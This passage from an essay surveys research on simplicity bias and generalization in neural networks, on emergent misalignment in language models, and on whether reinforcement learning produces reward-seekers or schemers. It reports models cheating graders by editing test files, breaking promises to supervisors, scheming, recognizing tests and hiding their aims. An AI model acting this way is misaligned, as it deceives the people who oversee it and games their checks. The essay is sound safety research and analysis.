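The simplicity forecast was correct. Scrambling all 49 complex features did not change how the trained networks ranked the examples, while scrambling the simple one left the networks no better than chance. The result held with up to 249 complex features. Given one five-band feature and many seven-band features, the networks used the five-band one. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one hidden layer.

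They then changed the simple feature so that it could give the right answer only 95 percent of the time, while each seven-band feature was still always right. The networks used the simple feature anyway and scored about 95 percent on new examples. Without the simple feature in the data, the same networks learned the seven-band features and scored 100 percent.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the usual forecast. The unreliable feature was the simplest one, but it didn't fit all the training data. The networks still got between 98 and 99.9 percent of the training examples right, apparently by memorizing many of the exceptions. A simple rule plus a long list of exceptions is probably more complicated than a seven-band rule with none, so although the networks relied on the simplest feature, they probably didn't learn the simplest function that fit the data.

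It is also in some tension with the coin experiment. Shah's networks kept a simple feature that reduced their accuracy on new examples by 5 percent, while the CoinRun agent mostly abandoned a simple rule that would have reduced its reward by about 1 percent. The two systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a forecaster would have to know how much lost accuracy or reward is enough to make a network abandon a simple rule, and these results don't suggest a single answer.

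The measure also captures a narrow kind of simplicity. A program that checks which of seven bands a number falls in is very short, so the experiment mostly compares gradual functions with functions that flip back and forth. Its result therefore fits Teney's finding that standard networks have trouble with rapidly alternating functions, but is little evidence about program length. The measure is hard to apply to ordinary data, too. Shah and colleagues tested networks on images in which a handwritten digit sat above a photograph of a car or truck. They judged the digits to be simpler without counting pieces. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that such studies rely on partly artificial data because nobody has a general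 and rigorous definition of a feature.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits seem like an ideal test because physicists already know the simple law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The transformer's predictions were almost perfect on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

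Most people would have said that the simplest rule behind the data was Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the transformer had learned it, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, on examples of the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples. Its predictions of the force were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to describe what the network was doing in five different samples of solar systems, and got a different formula each time. One was

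$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which leaves out distance altogether. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample.

The network may have learned only as much as its task required. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they asked such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. In the orbit simulation, the planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse round the sun. A network could predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve, as Kepler might have done, without working out any force.

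*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this explanation and a way to change the result. One problem was that Vafa's network received positions as labels for 7,000 bins along each axis, with nothing to indicate which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added noise to them in training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. It predicted orbits better than the best version that used bins, but it still seemed to be fitting ellipses.

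The decisive change was to limit how much of the orbit the network could see. Newton's law needs only two recent positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where r⃗ᵢ is the planet's current position measured from the sun, and GM sets the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could see different numbers of past positions, then tested how accurately they could read off the force, and the size and shape of the ellipse, from the networks' internal activity.

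| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same data led one network to something like Newton's law and the other to something like Kepler's ellipses. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because fitting a curve to a hundred positions reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

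Knowing that Newton's law needs only two positions, and how many positions the network had access to, would have been more useful than calling the law the simplest rule, which would not have predicted which network learned it. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions for this reason, though they describe the effect of changing the limit as surprising. Being able to read the force from a network's activity, as in their test, doesn't prove that the network uses it, and they studied a simpler simulation than Vafa's. However, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to test it can corrupt the physics it had learned, so tests like Vafa's might underestimate what networks have learned.

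Sometimes the data cannot determine the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like a spring joining the planet to the sun. With suitable units, a planet at distance 1 moves in the same circle at the same speed under both forces, so even an endless, error-free recording would not show which one was acting. The spring's formula is shorter, so someone who preferred the shorter law would choose it, and would be wrong if the force were gravity.

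A different experiment easily distinguishes the two forces. A planet released from rest at distance 2 accelerates towards the sun at 2 units under the spring force and at 1/4 unit under gravity. Norton's curves also agreed closely within the data but diverged outside it.

### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

Language models have recently generalized in a surprising way. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained several models on code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, but they also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways on unrelated questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

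*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), mentions a survey in which experts, asked before the result was published, found it highly unexpected. If those experts were relying on a sense of which change was simplest, it misled them.

One can now easily argue for the opposite ranking. "Behave badly" is a shorter rule than "behave badly when writing code", because the narrow rule needs a condition, much as "grue" does in English. But someone defending the experts could say that the narrow rule changes a well-behaved model less, since it leaves its behavior on other tasks as it was. Without a measure of simplicity, each side can call its own answer the simpler one.

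Soligo and colleagues later argued in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Easier" could mean that the general solution takes fewer parameters, fits the training data better or appears earlier in training. Other experiments provide evidence on each of these possibilities, but their results don't all agree.

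**Parameters.** *Model Organisms* shows that a very small change to a network's parameters can produce the broad change in behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two lists of numbers to one of the network's tables of parameters. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the table. The adapter's size is close to a direct measurement of parameter simplicity, but showing that the broad solution is simpler would also require the size of the smallest adapter that produces only the narrow behaviour.

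*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a narrow solution that fits the training data at least as well as the general one. It found no strong examples of models that had similar or lower training error but behaved better elsewhere. We would expect this if the general solution were easier to reach, although other training methods might still find a narrow one.

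**Order of learning.** *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests instead that the narrow behaviour was simpler, if networks learn the simplest behaviour first. Its models mastered the training task before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. The study found broad misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among very large ones, whereas *Model Organisms* reports it in models as small as half a billion parameters. Some of the difference may come from the data sets, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues designed the ones in *Model Organisms* to produce the effect more cleanly.

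### A character the model already knew

Another explanation is that the training brings out a kind of character that the model learned from its original training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports patterns of activity inside models that match "misaligned personas", including a toxic one. Strengthening these patterns makes a model behave worse, and weakening them makes it behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened a single pattern in well-behaved models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

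This could explain why insecure code had no such effect when it was presented as educational. A villain might hide a security hole in someone's program, but a teacher might write the same code for a class.

The training text could also explain why the general solution is easy, if it is. For a model that has read thousands of stories about villains, "act like a villain" may be a very short instruction, because it refers to something the model already represents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a mechanism of this sort. The researchers identified the relevant patterns before they trained any misaligned model, so they were not just describing a model that had already gone wrong. On this account, the simplicity of the general rule depends on what was in the training text. Sober and Norton would say that this fact about the text supports the prediction,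 and that "simple" is shorthand for it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that there is one general evil character. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training example in the model's internal activity. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the questions that had been closer. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Models that had only been told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently.

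Li and colleagues also found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment on average when presented as code rather than advice. In another test, they removed the pattern associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. But when they removed the corresponding pattern taken from a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 percent. If different data sets produce different kinds of broad misbehaviour, there may not be one general rule whose simplicity we could compare with that of the narrow one.

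The distances come from the model before training, so a forecaster could have used them in advance. The reported correlations slightly overstate the relationship, because Li and colleagues show the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, which they could know only afterwards. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and it predicts which questions will get the worst answers, which can't be predicted from "the model will learn the simplest rule" alone.

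### Forecasting before training

A fair test of the simplest-rule forecast would start with a stated measure of simplicity that someone can apply without knowing the result. For emergent misalignment, the measure might be the size of the smallest adapter that produces each behaviour. Researchers would use it to rank the candidate rules and publish the ranking before training. They would then test the trained model on inputs outside the training data where the rules give different answers, as Yuan and Liu do when they release the planet from a new distance. They would also have to repeat the test across many models and data sets and report the failures, since a few successes could be luck.

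The predicted outcome also needs a definition. Without one, a forecast of "broad misalignment" could count as a success in one model and a failure in another that behaves no better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts misbehaviour as emergent only if training caused it, it appears outside the subject of the training data, and it isn't just a loss of ability. The paper compares eight kinds of misbehaviour and shows that models with the same score on Betley's original questions can misbehave in different ways.

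Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test with most of these features, though they didn't design it to test simplicity. It contains over 5,000 questions of the form "will training this model on this data noticeably increase this kind of misbehaviour?", covering 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecaster has to answer before the model is trained. Chen and colleagues reserved the five most capable models and some of the data sets for the final test, so a method can't succeed by memorizing earlier results.

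One measure of the forecasts was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased got a higher forecast than one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models, given a description of the case and a sample of the data, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The best method scored 0.80. It uses a language model to read the data and rate how consistently and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour increased in past cases and how prone the model being trained already is to it.

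The method's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Always forecasting 22 percent, roughly how often misbehaviour increased in the test, would give about 0.172. The evidence still has large gaps, since the questions about misbehaviour were multiple choice, the training sets had only 1,000 examples each, and none of the training used reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data, it was unclear whether this helped in open-ended conversations.

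None of the four quantities in the formula measures simplicity. A researcher who thinks simplicity predicts generalization could add a simplicity score, computed before training, as a fifth quantity and see whether the forecasts for the held-out models improve.

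## Does reinforcement learning favour a single general motive?

Predictions that training will produce a reward-seeker or a schemer are mostly about reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues left out of their forecasting test. Reward-seekers and schemers each have one aim that covers every task. The alternative is a system with several narrower motives, each suited to some tasks. People who expect a single motive have often argued that it is simpler. Some recent work gives a different reason: reinforcement learning strengthens a motive more if the motive is useful in more places.

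### How behaviour selects motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that a motive gains influence in training if the actions it leads to cause training to reinforce it. A motive's influence is how much the AI's actions would change, and in how many situations, if we removed the motive. A motive is a tendency to choose actions that the AI believes will bring about some result, which can be as narrow as having a closing bracket for every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motive" to summarize behaviour, so their model doesn't need the network to have a separate part that stores a goal. Belrose and Pope reject the idea of such a part.

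A coding agent might earn reward for passing tests and for getting a high score from a second network that rates its code. Its actions affect the test results and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which motives still have influence when developers deploy the AI, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards. Motives aimed at very different points in this chain can earn full reward. A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself. A schemer aims at something later, such as a world with more paperclips in twenty years. An AI with a patchwork of motives aims at several earlier things, such as passing the tests and getting a high score from the second network.

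Training can fail to favour a motive that is closely connected with reward. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training will reinforce the motive. If it learns to edit the file, editing will raise the number but not the reward that training uses, so it will not reinforce the motive. How strongly training favours this motive therefore depends on what the AI can do.

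The motive developers intend may earn less than all three. If some of the tests are faulty, an AI that cares only about writing correct code will fail them, while a reward-seeker will find a way to pass. But training rarely continues until only the highest-scoring behaviour remains. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more, and so stay closer to what they learned from text. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that a reward function can evaluate only the motives the AI's exploration reaches.

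### What could break the tie

If several motives earn the same reward, something else must determine which one training produces. The essay lists possible pressures, which favour different motives.

| Pressure | Favours | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Reward-seekers and schemers | Patchworks |
| Counting | Schemers | Reward-seekers |
| Speed | Patchworks, then reward-seekers | Schemers |
| Disuse | Reward-seekers | Schemers |
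| Salience | The motive developers intended | The others |

One motive that covers every task may take fewer parameters than a patchwork of separate motives, so simplicity counts against the patchwork. The counting argument is that a great many long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme.

The speed argument is about how much an AI has to work out before it acts. A schemer has to reason that its goal requires influence, that influence requires reward, and that reward requires passing the tests. A reward-seeker can start from the reward, and an AI with a habit of passing tests can skip that step too. Training would favour shorter reasoning more strongly if developers penalized long written reasoning. However, a schemer or a reward-seeker could rely on quick habits for most of its work and think about its goal only in unusual situations. It would still have to recognize those situations, because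 otherwise it would behave just like a patchwork.

According to the disuse argument, a schemer's willingness to turn against its developers may never affect what it does in training. Training would then never reinforce that willingness, and it may gradually disappear, leaving a system that just pursues reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also frame this as a simplicity argument, because a network without the unused circuitry would be simpler. But unused circuitry doesn't lower the reward either, so whether it disappears depends on what else changes the network's parameters.

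If a schemer avoids the extra thinking by pursuing reward automatically, its long-term goal does nothing during training and is more likely to weaken from disuse.

Salience depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Developers may train the model on documents that describe the character they want, and its training data also includes a great deal about how decent people behave. Both could make the intended motive an easy starting point, although emergent misalignment suggests that pretraining can make bad characters easy to reach too. The essay predicts that pretraining will matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning, while disuse will continue to have an effect.

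Mallen and Shlegeris do not estimate how strong any of these pressures is. Carlsmith's rough figures for schemers cover only simplicity and speed, so we can't use them to estimate the net effect of all the pressures on the list. A forecast based only on simplicity has no clear justification.

Developers also select among models when they test them and decide which to deploy. For example, they could credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. A schemer would refuse because it wants to be deployed. So would an AI that wanted influence for its own sake, which is one reason Redwood Research doesn't think reward-seeking is especially favoured over other simple motives that do well in training. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave systems that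 are better at hiding what they want.

### Why a general motive could grow faster

Suppose an AI is trained in a new environment, meaning a new kind of task with its own grader. It has no habit suited to this environment, but it can work out what the grader will reward. If it succeeds, it does so because of a motive that applies in every environment, such as wanting reward or long-term power, and training strengthens that motive. Across a hundred environments, training can reinforce a general motive in all of them but a narrow habit in only one. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. The model learns something from each passage about both that passage and language in general, and the general lessons add up.

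This argument assumes that training varies the kinds of grader as well as the tasks. A company might use thousands of tasks but only a few kinds of grader, such as automatic tests and one network that scores answers. An AI could then earn full reward with one motive for each kind of grader, and would rarely face a situation where only a general motive would help.

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns the argument into a small mathematical model. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, r the average reward on those attempts, and l the average reward on the others. The average reward overall is

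$$R = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

Training is assumed to push p, r and l in whatever direction raises R. The model tracks each of them by its log-odds, which for p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If all three are equally easy to change, the log-odds of p and l rise at these rates:

$$\text{reward-seeking:}\quad p(1-p)(r-l) \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary skill:}\quad (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

Reward-seeking spreads during training only while it earns more reward than acting without it, and it spreads slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, the AI keeps getting better at the task without seeking reward, which closes the gap in reward between the two.

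Suppose an AI reasons about reward in one attempt out of 1,000, and earns 0.9 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. Reward-seeking then grows at a rate of 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.4, or about 0.0004, while ordinary skill grows at a rate of about 0.25. Ordinary skill improves more than 600 times as fast, so it catches up before reward-seeking has become noticeably more common.

Now suppose there are 1,000 environments like this one, and that reward-seeking learned in one carries over fully to all the others, but ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all. The rate for reward-seeking is now 1,000 times as high, at about 0.4, while ordinary skill in each environment still improves at 0.25, so reward-seeking takes over before ordinary skill can catch up. If r stays at 0.9, the tipping point is about 570 environments. For an AI that starts by reasoning about reward in only one attempt out of 10,000, it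 is about 5,700. The essay similarly finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over.

The result depends heavily on how well reward-seeking and ordinary skill each transfer between environments. If only 1 percent of the effect on reward-seeking carried over to each other environment, the tipping point in the example would rise from 570 to about 57,000. If ordinary skill carried over as well as reward-seeking did, adding more identical environments would make no difference. In the essay's simulations with differing environments, more variety still favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skill.

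The model also assumes that an AI can eventually earn full reward by either route, and that improving at a task by one route doesn't help with the other. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models where researchers can set the starting conditions.

One reader raised two further problems. The first is that arithmetic probably also transfers well between environments, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking, so varied training might mostly strengthen useful general skills. The second is that reward-seeking may depend on ordinary skill. An AI that knows its grader rewards working programs still has to write one, and if it can already do so, thinking about the grader may only add work. A footnote in the essay argues instead that if ordinary skill also improves the attempts that involve reasoning about reward,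 reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer and wins more easily.

### Generality without simplicity

These equations don't measure how simple a motive is. A habit of ending every answer with a polite phrase has a very short description, but it earns reward only from graders who like politeness. Reward-seeking may need complicated beliefs about many different graders, yet it can help earn reward from all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking could win even if it took far more parameters than other motives.

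This argument therefore relies on generality where the older arguments relied on simplicity, and generality is easier to check. Researchers can count the environments in a training run, and they could train a model in one environment and measure how much its reasoning about reward increases in another. On Sober and Norton's view, "training favours reward-seeking because it is simple" might be a reasonable shorthand for such claims about generality, if they turned out to be true.

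Teun van der Weij and colleagues take a step towards such measurements in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making some traits more common during reinforcement learning, and check it on several training set-ups and models. Measurements of this kind could help to test whether varied training strengthens reward-seeking, which the toy model can only suggest.

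There is also evidence that training can leave a model with several motives or strategies. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Anthropic researchers found a model that cared about cheating its graders when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others, and rarely schemed otherwise. It may have cared about both values all along, but the example shows that even scheming need not look like the pursuit of one goal. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems, instead of settling on one. However, problem-solving strategies may not behave like motives.

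The order of events could also matter. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try at the start. If the grader catches and penalizes an AI's early attempt to cheat, the AI might never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't be much use for predicting motives if such accidents are important.

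### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Some models reason about their graders. Researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but included a stray block of data indicating that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model worked out that an even number would be rewarded and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. A reward-seeker also normally behaves like a model that wants to help, because graders mostly reward helpful behaviour.

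In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. To change those beliefs, they trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader rewards. They did this instead of only stating it in the prompt, since a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

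Changing only the belief about the grader was not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early experiment, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law, and switched to that style.

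Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers a feature f, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If G stands for the grader, D for the other party, and R for how often the copy's code has the feature, the grader gap is

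$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and about 0 for one that ignores both. The gap was also calculated in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they had some reason to know. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training hadn't fully overcome this.

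Redwood Research provided a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two models, which learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their code. After this training, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b on the list-building feature was 86 points, up from 33. For Kimi K2.5, which had seemed to Redwood to have learned to cheat less strongly, it was 15, up from 2.

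These increases are some evidence for a general motive. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why a model changed how it builds lists, and the invented documents never mentioned the cheats. But building lists and editing test files are both programming tasks, so the result doesn't show that the motive would extend to other kinds of work.

### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the others. The gaps within pairs that excluded the grader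 changed much less, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to whatever they read. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or mixed on others.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't complete its work without it. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

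| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under those conditions might have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

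All of this comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model may only mean the set-up needs more work.

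The o3 results fit the argument from generality, but they don't test it directly. The later checkpoints had more reinforcement learning, but nobody compared them with models that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on fewer kinds of task. Reward-seeking could have grown just because it earned more reward on coding tasks, even if it was no use elsewhere. The study also didn't measure how many parameters reward-seeking takes, so it doesn't show that training selected it for being simple.

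The method also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. A schemer that sought approval during training could have as large a grader gap as a pure reward-seeker, although the two might behave very differently when nobody was grading them.

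Even written reasoning of the second sort would not show that simplicity was the cause. A model that reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect its later goals might have learned to do so from texts about AI training. Or reinforcement learning might have strengthened the reasoning because it happened to accompany high-scoring actions. Neither explanation requires the reasoning, or the goals behind it, to be simple.
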